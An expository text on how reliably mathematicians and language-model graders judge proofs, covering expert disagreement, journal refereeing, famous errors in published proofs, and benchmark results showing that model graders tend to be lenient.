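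Experts can apply different standards even when they have the same information. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most did not change their minds. This suggests that most had not simply overlooked the problem, although some may have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given. The researchers conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

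Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, reply that such disagreement is mostly limited to unusual arguments. They asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to the summary by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a visual one. More than 98% agreed on each of the other three, accepting the two conventional proofs and rejecting an argument that only gave evidence from examples. Weber and Czocher add that the mathematicians regarded the two disputed proofs as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

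This is good evidence that mathematicians agree about conventional proofs without obvious defects. But neither of the two conventional proofs had a questionable step that divided readers, as the student's proof about divisibility by 3 did. Graders of model-written proofs often have to decide whether a missing step matters, and rarely whether a picture counts as a proof. The student's proof is the closer comparison for judging missing steps.

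The Open Proof Corpus's rules settle many such questions in advance, which probably explains why so few of its disagreements were about standards. Its 90.4% agreement rate is what to expect from trained judges who share rules. Experts without shared rules would probably agree less often, at least on proofs with missing steps.

### Measuring a model against human marks

Human disagreement limits what a comparison with human marks can show about a model grader. Dekoninck and colleagues had models judge 292 proofs from the corpus and compared the verdicts with the human labels. These are some of the results, all for models from 2025:

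| Model | Agreement with labels, one verdict | Agreement, majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1 did. Scores also depended on whose proofs a model was grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own.

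Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs as well as humans do, since GPT-5's scores are close to the 90.4% agreement between two judges. Both figures measure how well a second grader matches a first, so they are comparable in that respect. But the human figure comes from all the proofs that two judges graded, not from these 292, and GPT-5's scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The result also held less well on harder mathematics. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, GPT-5 matched the labels 83.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9%. Without a human agreement rate for those solutions, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to mistakes in the labels.

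A model could score higher than the 90.4% agreement between human judges. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect grader would match 95% of them. But if the judges often miss the same errors, as in the earlier example where each was wrong 12% of the time, a perfect grader would match only 88%. A second human judge would still match 90.4% and so appear to be the better grader. Once scores pass about 90%, a higher score could mean either that a model grades better or that it makes the same mistakes as the judges.

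A similar calculation applies to marks out of 7. The two Trojan-Bench annotators' marks correlated at 0.89. If each mark were the true mark plus independent noise of the same size, a perfect grader's marks would correlate at √0.89, or about 0.94, with either annotator's. A model with a QWK of 0.76 against one annotator would match that annotator about as well as the other annotator does, but this would not show that the model's marks were as accurate as the other annotator's.

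In the coursework study, two human graders agreed about the solution to the last part of the question 93% of the time. An automatic grader that Mahinpei and colleagues built from OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with each of them only 33% of the time, a gap far too large for human error to explain. Across the whole question, the automatic grader often found the same mistakes as the assistants but deducted more marks for them.

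Researchers can get more reliable labels by having several experts grade each proof and settle their differences, as with the adjudicated marks in *QEDBENCH*. Having an expert reread only the proofs on which the model and the label disagree takes less work. This corrects some labels but leaves every error that both the model and the first judge missed.

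## Journal refereeing and errors in published proofs

Unlike an olympiad marker, a journal referee has no marking scheme or reference solution, because the theorem is new, and usually nobody else checks the proof for the journal. Mathematicians call this work *refereeing* and keep the word *reviewing* for the short summaries of published papers in *Mathematical Reviews*. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and about 100 referees' reports. It concludes that mathematicians trust a refereed proof more than an unrefereed one but don't regard it as certain.

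### What editors ask for

A referee has to judge whether the result is important enough for the journal and whether the proof is correct. At the most prestigious journals, editors first ask senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on the paper's importance. If that is favourable, they then ask someone, often a younger mathematician, to check the proofs. According to Greiffenhagen (2023), this practice arose partly because submissions were increasing.

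The people Greiffenhagen interviewed said they spend eight to ten hours checking an average paper. Some had spent 50 hours, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Because checking takes this long, editors tend to ask for only one report on correctness, and some regard a second as a waste of scarce effort. They make exceptions for especially notable results and for papers that combine methods from different fields.

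Journals give referees few instructions beyond a deadline. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, asked 27 editors what they expected of referees, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about proofs, six said that the referee should check every proof in detail, and five said only some of them. One of the six added that checking some would be enough in practice. The editors allowed an average of about 14 weeks for a 20-page paper, but their estimates of the hours needed to check it ranged from 5 to 80. On average, they estimated that 52% of referees check correctness well. These are the opinions of a few editors, and editors who answer such a survey may care more about refereeing than those who don't.

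The American Mathematical Society's guidelines require only that the referee be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate. Responsibility for the proof stays with the author. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the author was 100% responsible and the referee was also 85% responsible.

Referees' reports vary accordingly. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others write that the results seem correct, or that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall argument. Some comment only on the first half of the paper. An editor who has already kept the author waiting for months may accept the paper based on one of these weaker reports. Because reports are confidential, later readers can't tell how closely anyone checked the paper.

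### Which parts get a close reading

The referees Greiffenhagen interviewed first work out the structure of the argument, then look for the places where it needs something new. Few referees check each step in order from the first line. An expert who has worked on the problem often knows in advance where the difficulty lies. One said he would open a 70-page paper at page 37, because the hard part had to be there.

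Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a theorem stronger than they thought possible, a method they believe is too weak to prove it, or a sudden drop in the level of detail. They skip parts that look routine or that they think they could prove themselves. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part carefully, thought it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

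This is a sensible way for a referee to spend ten hours. It is good at catching proofs that fail at the known obstacle, but it often misses mistakes in passages that look standard. Authors usually fix the mistakes they notice, so the surviving errors are likely to be in passages that both author and referee regard as safe.

The author's name matters too. Most journals tell the referee who wrote the paper, and editors admit that a mathematician with a good record gets a lighter check than someone who has just finished a doctorate. This trust has limits, since referees look harder when a well-known author moves into a new field, and some authors are known for sloppy papers. The effect also appears outside refereeing. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* reports that most mathematicians accepted arguments they believed were by a colleague but were more critical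 of the same arguments when told that an undergraduate had written them. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society began to hide authors' names from referees at two of its journals. Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees doubted that this could work, because referees can often guess the author or find the paper online.

Readers of the published article may check even less. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine successful research mathematicians. Six said they sometimes read a journal proof to check whether it is correct, although some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they assume a published proof is correct and read it for its ideas. All nine read proofs for ideas that might help their own research. Dreher and Heinze (2018) describe a survey in which 40 German mathematicians said, on average, that they often accept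 a theorem if its proof was published long ago and nobody has contradicted it since. Full professors relied on journals and colleagues less often than doctoral students did.

### When a referee is not convinced

Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. Much more often, they reach a step they cannot follow and ask for details, which the author usually supplies. Sometimes the fault is the referee's. In one second-round report in Greiffenhagen's collection, the referee admits that a step they had objected to was straightforward after all. In other cases the author fills one gap and opens another, or discovers that the gap can't be filled and withdraws the paper.

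Occasionally referees doubt a proof but cannot find a mistake in it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague. They did not believe the proof, but could not find an error. Another editor got no replies about a paper, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found what was wrong.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Mochizuki posted the papers in 2012. The mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix wrote notes arguing that they do not contain a proof, but in 2021 a journal of which Mochizuki is chief editor published the papers. Publication did not settle the dispute, and Greiffenhagen describes mathematicians as divided, with many suspending judgement.

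Because most papers have only one technical referee, there is little data on how often two would agree. Geist and colleagues therefore studied conferences, where several people assess each submission. They reduced the assessments to accept, borderline and reject, and calculated a weighted kappa that counts a disagreement by one category as half an agreement. The one mathematics conference in their data had a kappa of 0.78. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems, had kappas from 0.20 to 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13.

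Referees seem to agree more when papers consist of proofs, but they were judging whole papers, and their recommendations depend on novelty and interest as well as correctness. Conference referees may also recommend acceptance while admitting that they did not follow the proofs. Löwe has since concluded that applying measures of rater agreement to peer review data cannot show whether mathematics is exceptional in how much its referees agree.

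### How often published proofs are wrong

A published result can be wrong because the theorem is false or only because the proof is faulty. A false theorem has counterexamples, so no proof of it can be repaired. A true theorem with a faulty proof still needs a correct proof, but anyone who has used the theorem has relied on a true statement. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake in his own paper while reading the printer's proofs, after the referee had missed it and a leading journal, *Inventiones Mathematicae*, had accepted the paper. He withdrew it, and two years later someone else proved the same result correctly.

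Published figures seldom reflect this distinction, and most are impressions. In 1972 the mathematician Philip Davis repeated a remark by a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Davis says the editor was partly joking, and a flaw could be anything from a misprint to a false theorem. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in the 1990s that as many as a third of published papers might contain incorrect theorems or proofs, but he was explicit that the evidence was anecdotal. In an opinion piece that Geist and colleagues quote, the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson says that he often finds mistakes in journal articles, and believes that most papers in most refereed journals get no real refereeing. Greiffenhagen's editors, who have seen many papers, generally thought serious mistakes were rare, but they hear only about the mistakes that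 someone found.

In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat listed about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. His list shows that good mathematicians publish mistakes, but not how often, because it doesn't include a count of the papers searched. Estimating the error rate properly would require experts to check randomly chosen papers far more thoroughly than the referees did, which could take weeks for each paper.

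Published corrections and retractions are easier to count, but they too are a poor measure. Before a journal prints a correction, someone has to read the paper closely, notice the error and report it, and then the author and editor have to act. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one paper in ten has a serious error, that a third of papers get a close reading after publication, that such a reading finds half of the errors, and that half of the errors found lead to a correction. Then

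$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac13\times\frac12\times\frac12=\frac{1}{120},$$

so corrections would suggest an error rate twelve times too low. Errors can disappear from the record at any of these stages. Specialists may know that a lemma is wrong and tell one another without writing it down. Stoimenow (2022) criticises the way journals responded when questions arose about the correctness of particular papers, and blames complacency among academics. Those cases are no more a random sample than Lecat's, but they make it hard to treat the absence of a correction as evidence that a paper is sound. Counts of corrections can also mislead in the other direction if they include notices that only fix a misprint.

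### Kempe, Wiles and Voevodsky

The four-colour conjecture is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He correctly showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set such a country aside and assumed that the rest of the map could be coloured with four colours. He then had to free one of the colours for the missing country. To do this, he took a connected patch of countries in two colours, say red and green, and swapped the colours throughout it. This is safe because every country bordering the patch is blue or yellow.

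When the missing country has five neighbours, one swap may not be enough, so Kempe made two, in different patches. Either swap alone is harmless, but the patches can touch. For example, a green country in a red and green patch may border a blue country in a red and blue patch. Swapping the colours in both patches then turns both countries red.

In 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper, Percy Heawood published a map on which the method fails. He could not repair the proof, but he used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the original conjecture in 1976 with a long computer calculation.

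In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Nick Katz, one of the referees, worked through his share of the manuscript with a colleague that summer and e-mailed Wiles questions almost daily. Wiles could answer nearly all of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. The argument did not establish a bound that the rest of the proof needed. Greiffenhagen notes that Katz had earlier attended a lecture course in which Wiles presented the proof, and had missed the problem. Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way round it in September 1994, and the corrected proof was published the following year.

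In this case, refereeing worked as intended and exposed the error within months. But few papers concern such a famous theorem and have several expert referees and an author who answers questions every day.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a 2014 essay. One was in a paper from the early 1990s on the theory of motives, a part of algebraic geometry. From 1993 onwards, groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while another Fields medallist, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked each step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications.

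The other error was worse, because the theorem itself was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published a result in 1991 about describing the shapes of spaces algebraically. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the result was false. Simpson had not located the mistake in the original proof, so the error could have been in Simpson's own argument. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced themselves that it did not apply. Voevodsky found the error in 2013, according to the blog post *The Reader Number*. By then he was campaigning for proofs that a computer can check.

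### Does use protect the important results?

Mathematicians often answer worries about refereeing by saying that important results get tested after publication. People build on them, prove them again by other methods and teach them in seminars, so a serious mistake should come to light. Andersen (2021), in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, argues that mathematicians accept a purported proof only after several experts have checked it. The Clay Mathematics Institute applies the same idea to its million-dollar prizes by requiring that a solution has been in print for at least two years and is generally accepted by mathematicians.

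*The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) gives a good reason to want several readers. Experts check a proof in different ways, depending on what they know and how they prefer to work, so each additional expert who finds no error makes a substantial one less likely. But readers can share blind spots, as the judges of the Open Proof Corpus may have done. Experts in one field tend to agree about which steps are hard and which are routine, and if they all go straight to the hard steps, they may miss a mistake in a routine one. This probably happened with the readers of Voevodsky's paper on motives. He thought that a technical argument by a trusted author, similar to arguments known to be correct, hardly ever gets a detailed check.

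Mathematicians who use a theorem test its statement more directly than its proof. A false theorem may lead them to an absurd result that they can trace back to it, but a true theorem with a bad proof never will. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but the theorem is true, so no map could have contradicted it, and only someone reading the argument could find the error.

A second proof by a different method gives better protection, since it supports the theorem even if the first proof fails, but it can also be wrong. For about a decade, the four-colour conjecture seemed to have two independent proofs, both of which were flawed. Peter Guthrie Tait published the second in 1880, and Julius Petersen showed in 1891 that it was incorrect.

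Many people can also rely on an important theorem whose proof very few have checked. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem about surfaces of least area runs to 1,728 pages in preprint. In a passage that Geist and colleagues quote, Thomas Hales says he would consider himself very fortunate to work through it in a year, and asks whether the reputations of the author and editors are reason enough to cite it.

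The argument is weakest for ordinary papers that hardly anyone uses. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that the referee may be the only person who ever reads a paper carefully. Some mathematicians reply that an error in a paper nobody reads does no harm, but that is true only while the paper stays unread, and a paper that has gone unread for years looks as reliable as one that many people have tested. If 1% of published theorems were false and an author relied on 20 of them picked at random, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The real risk for most papers should be lower, because the theorems that authors cite most have had the most testing, but it is higher for anyone working from an obscure source. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a doctoral student who was finishing his thesis when the two of them found that his result could not be true.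 The student had checked all his own computations, but the mistake was in a published paper he had relied on.

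## How a language model grades a proof, and how its marks compare with experts'

A model grader is usually a general-purpose language model with no special training in marking. A program sends it instructions, a problem and a proof, and the model replies with an analysis and a mark. This exchange is called a *grading call*.

### One grading call

Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader, a well-documented example, is the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model with a fixed prompt. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to mark solutions to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced.

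One of the basic problems asks for all strictly increasing functions g on the real numbers that take every real value and satisfy g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried a linear function, g(x) = ax + b, and found that a must be 5 and b must be 0. It checked that 5x works and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 never considered nonlinear functions in its proof.

A program inserts four texts into the grading prompt: the problem, a correct reference solution, a list of what earns credit on this problem, and o3's proof. The instructions around them describe the model as an expert IMO grader and give a general scale: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for a nearly complete one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress, and 0 for anything less. If the scale and the list conflict, the model must follow the list.

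The model must then study the reference solution and the list, check each step of the proof, decide how much real progress the proof mak, and choose a mark, in that order. To grade this proof well, it would accept the algebra, identify the assumption that g is linear, and check whether the list gives any credit for finding 5x. Luong and colleagues say that such a solution would earn few points or none in a proof contest.

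The reply is prose, so the program has to find the mark in it. The model must write the mark only once, between a pair of tags. The program reads the first tagged mark, so it would record a provisional one if the model put that in tags and later revised it. In another of the team's prompts, the model must end its reply with one of four words, such as "partial". A short script reads the last word. If it isn't one of the four, the team uses a second model call to find the verdict in the reply.

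Some replies contain no mark. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had to repeat just under 2% of calls, some of them because the model reached its output limit before coming to a conclusion. Repeating a successful call can also change the mark. When Grayzel ran one grader four times on the same 200 proofs, its agreement with experts varied between about 83% and 88%. The share of verdicts that changed may well have been larger than that difference, because changes that increase agreement partly cancel those that reduce it.

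Prompts also differ in how strictly the model must follow the marking scheme. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and instructs the model not to require the same lemmas or technique. ProofAutoGrader's prompt describes the reference solution as only one valid approach, but it limits partial credit to progress listed in the scheme. Under this prompt, a flawed proof by an unexpected method is therefore more likely to get no marks.

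### Pass/fail, four levels or eight marks

For a pass/fail verdict, the grader only has to decide whether the proof meets a threshold, which researchers set differently. The Open Proof Corpus passes a proof worth 5 out of 7, but Grayzel requires a 6.

ProofAutoGrader grades each proof as Correct, Almost, Partial or Incorrect, worth 7, 6, 1 and 0 points respectively. This is close to the olympiad tradition of separating solved problems from unsolved ones. But the experts who marked the same solutions could give any whole number from 0 to 7. To compare the two, Luong and colleagues count an expert's 4, 5 or 6 as Almost and a 1, 2 or 3 as Partial. Even a grader that always chose the right level would therefore give 6 to a proof that an expert gave 4, and its average error on the team's benchmark of graded proofs would be 3.9% of the scale.

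A grader that can use all eight marks also has to decide how much an unfinished argument is worth. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that a single call tends to overmark solutions that experts gave 0 to 4, although the same marks would agree well with the experts' if reduced to correct or not correct. The grader can reject an incomplete proof once it finds something missing, but to give fair partial credit it has to judge how far the argument has got. That is difficult if it can't finish the argument itself, and being able to solve the problem by another method doesn't help much.

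### Whole proofs and single steps

A mark for the whole proof does not show whether the grader found the real mistake. The grader could fail a proof because of a step that is sound. Some researchers therefore ask for a verdict on each step.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions, in separate steps, to 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level contests. After they removed unsuitable answers, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled every step using the official solutions for reference. Three rounds of review followed, and the work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half per solution.

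Under the strict labelling rules, a step counts as incorrect if it contains a mistake, lacks adequate support, or depends on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders on three tasks: judging each step, judging the whole solution (which counts as wrong if any step is wrong), and naming the first incorrect step. The scores below are harmonic means of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on incorrect ones. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score about 50 on the first task.

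| Grader | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

All six did better at judging whole solutions than at finding the first error, most by a wide margin. A grader can reach the right verdict on a flawed proof for the wrong reason, or by noticing only a later step that depends on the mistake. This matters little to someone who only wants a mark, but someone who has to repair the proof needs to know where it first goes wrong.

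The low scores come from graders that accept almost everything. GPT-4.1's results on single steps imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a *process reward model*, which gives each step a numerical score instead of a written analysis. Pandit and colleagues explain that such models estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer, not whether the step is justified. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark with easier problems, mostly with short answers.

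Asking for a verdict on every step can help a model find the first error in a proof. When Pandit and colleagues worked out the first error from the step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. But the score of a weaker model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

A rule that fails a proof whenever any step fails needs a grader that very rarely rejects a correct step. The solutions in Hard2Verify average just over nine steps. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will pass a correct nine-step proof only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the time.

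Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. The models nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the researchers take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a grader that called every step correct would be right about exactly the share of steps the model had written correctly. A model could therefore beat that figure by catching just a few mistakes.

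### Models and experts on the same proofs

ProofBench, which is unrelated to DeepMind's similarly named set, compares marks on the full 0 to 7 scale. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Five people with experience of the Putnam or a national olympiad marked them.

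Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. One scheme is for a 2025 USAMO problem in which contestants have to prove that a polynomial with a certain property has a root that isn't real. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials both lack the same power of x, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A proof that stops after the second stage can therefore get 3 points, a mark that is rare under traditional olympiad schemes. Allowing such marks probably leaves more room for disagreement in the middle of the scale.

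More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Among graders that used a single call, o3 came closest to the experts when it was given the reference solution and the marking scheme. Its marks were within one point of theirs on 76.5% of the proofs, with a mean absolute error of 0.96. The figure was 73.2% for GPT-5 and 39.7% for the older GPT-4o. These figures are only roughly comparable with the agreement between experts, because the models had to match marks that the experts had sometimes discussed to settle their differences.

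A figure like 76.5% should also be compared with a baseline. *RefGrader* calculates that on another set of proofs, from MathArena, a grader that gave every proof the most common mark would be within one point 56% of the time.

Luong and colleagues made a larger collection, IMO-GradingBench, with 1,000 solutions to the 30 advanced problems in their set. DeepMind's models produced the solutions during its preparation for IMO 2025, and human experts marked them from 0 to 7. The team chose about equal numbers at each of the four levels. A grader sees the problem and the solution, but no reference solution or marking scheme. In 2025, o3 chose the right level most often, 54.0% of the time, while always choosing the same level would be right about 25% of the time. The version of Gemini Deep Think that won gold at the IMO chose the right level 50.2% of the time, but its errors were smaller, averaging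 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points.

Newer graders do much better on the same collection, but they had an easier task. Grayzel gave models from 2026 the reference solution and compared only their pass/fail verdicts with the experts'. On a random sample of 200 solutions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%, and two much cheaper models did about as well. The experts failed 71.5% of the solutions, so a grader that failed every one would have agreed with them that often. Cohen's kappa for Opus was 0.68. The rise from 54.0% to 85.5% comes from a simpler scale and extra help as well as better models, so it can't be used to measure progress.

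The most recent results on the full scale are less encouraging. Ospanov and colleagues tested models on the 48 USAMO solutions with planted errors, where the two human annotators had a QWK of 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, and without them none scored above 0.53. In single calls with both aids, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.59 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.45. DeepSeek's marks were on average 0.69 points too low, and Gemini's were 1.35 points too high.

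These solutions are probably harder to mark than ordinary model proofs, because each is a correct solution that someone has deliberately damaged. A gap in a fundamental step can also lose points under several items of the scheme, so a grader that finds the gap but deducts for it only once may give too high a mark. With only six problems, one confusing scheme could affect a sixth of the results.

There is less evidence from outside olympiads. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, the kappa between two experts was 0.57 for one style of prompting and 0.52 for the other, and a model judge's kappa with each expert ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. On one topic, the experts attributed the errors to hallucination, while the judge labelled the same answers as using the wrong algorithm.

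### Why the averages look better than the single marks

Luong and colleagues had both ProofAutoGrader and human experts mark 840 solutions, one by each of 14 public models to each of the 60 problems. Across the 14 models, the correlation between ProofAutoGrader's average marks and the experts' was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. The researchers still recommend that humans check individual marks.

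The correlations and the advice can both be right, because errors on single proofs partly cancel in an average. Luong and colleagues compared the level ProofAutoGrader gave each of the 840 solutions with the expert's. The most common mistake was to confuse Incorrect with Partial, which are usually only a point or so apart. Suppose that, over 30 problems, the grader gives 1 instead of 0 on four proofs and 0 instead of 1 on three. Seven of the 30 marks are wrong, but the total is off by one point out of 210, less than half a percentage point.

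Larger errors can cancel too. One basic problem gives four positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt and asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. A model correctly wrote that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt, but then wrote that eight times the fourth root must be at least xyzt. This doesn't follow, because if x = 100 and the others are 1, the given condition holds, but eight times the fourth root is only about 25, while xyzt is 100. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step, and the human grader gave the proof 0. On a geometry problem, ProofAutoGrader made the opposite mistake, giving 0 to a proof that the human gave 6. That proof used an original method, and its main lemma left out a condition that was easy to supply. If the same model wrote both proofs, the two errors would partly cancel in its average score.

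A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let each mark be the expert's mark plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. Over k problems, the error in a model's average has standard deviation σ/√k. If the experts' averages for the different models have standard deviation s, the correlation between the two sets of averages should be about

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/k}}.$$

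For the 14 models on the 30 advanced problems, s is about 1.16 points. If σ were 2 points, the grader would be quite unreliable on any one proof, but the error in an average would be only 2/√30, or 0.37 points, and r would be 0.95. One might therefore expect a correlation of 0.93 from a grader that is often wrong by two points.

The correlation also depends on how much the models' scores differ. On the advanced problems, the experts' averages ranged from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available marks, with one model far ahead. Without that model, s falls to about 0.71 points and the predicted correlation to 0.89, even though the grader is the same. This may partly explain why ProofAutoGrader's correlation was only 0.87 on 170 of DeepMind's internal systems, if their scores were closer together.

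Averaging over many problems removes only errors that are as likely to raise a mark as to lower it. If the grader overmarks every model by the same amount, the scores are too high but the ranking doesn't change. If it favours some models, the ranking can be wrong however many problems are graded. This could easily happen, since Pandit and colleagues found that mistakes by stronger models were harder to catch than those by Claude Sonnet 4. A grader that misses more of the stronger models' mistakes will exaggerate their lead.

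### Which uses need reliable single marks

Good averages are enough for comparing models that are far apart, or for following a system's progress over many versions, but not for comparing models with similar scores. On the advanced problems, experts gave o3 20.5%, GPT-5 20.0%, Grok 4 18.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.6%. With σ at 2 points and 30 problems, the error in the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so an automatic grader would put these four in almost random order. It would take more than 700 problems to make a difference of 3 percentage points twice as large as this standard deviation.

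An olympiad score adds up only six marks. With the same σ, the error in the total would have a standard deviation of 2√6, or about 5 points out of 42, which could easily change a medal. The contestant also deserves the right mark on each problem, whatever the total.

Accepting a theorem depends on a single verdict, so there is nothing to average. Grayzel ran three cheap models on all 1,000 solutions, and the best single grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the experts on 87.3% of them. But experts had failed nearly one in five of the proofs it passed. The results imply that it passed about 81% of the correct proofs and 10% of the incorrect ones. If it graded 1,000 proofs of which only 100 were correct, it would pass about 81 correct proofs and 86 incorrect ones, so just over half of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. It also had a correct solution to compare with each proof, which nobody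 can provide for a new theorem.

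## Where model graders go wrong

Most model graders that researchers have tested accept bad proofs more often than they reject good ones, so they mark proofs higher than experts do. This tendency is called *leniency*.

### Leniency

*QEDBENCH*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how lenient model graders are in university mathematics. Its 272 problems cover ten fields and come mostly from textbooks and qualifying exams. Five models wrote proofs: OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 proofs. Two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

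The scale ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed 0.9 to pass. A mark of 0.9 meant one small oversight, such as a missing edge case or a fact left unexplained. An actual error, even an isolated one, brought the mark down to 0.75. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven model graders marked the same proofs, and these are the results for three of them:

| Grader | All proofs passed | Correct proofs passed | Incorrect proofs passed |
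|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 88% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 74.8% |

The middle column can be calculated from the other two and the experts' pass rate. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the proofs that the experts failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled: it wrongly passed about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed about 8%.

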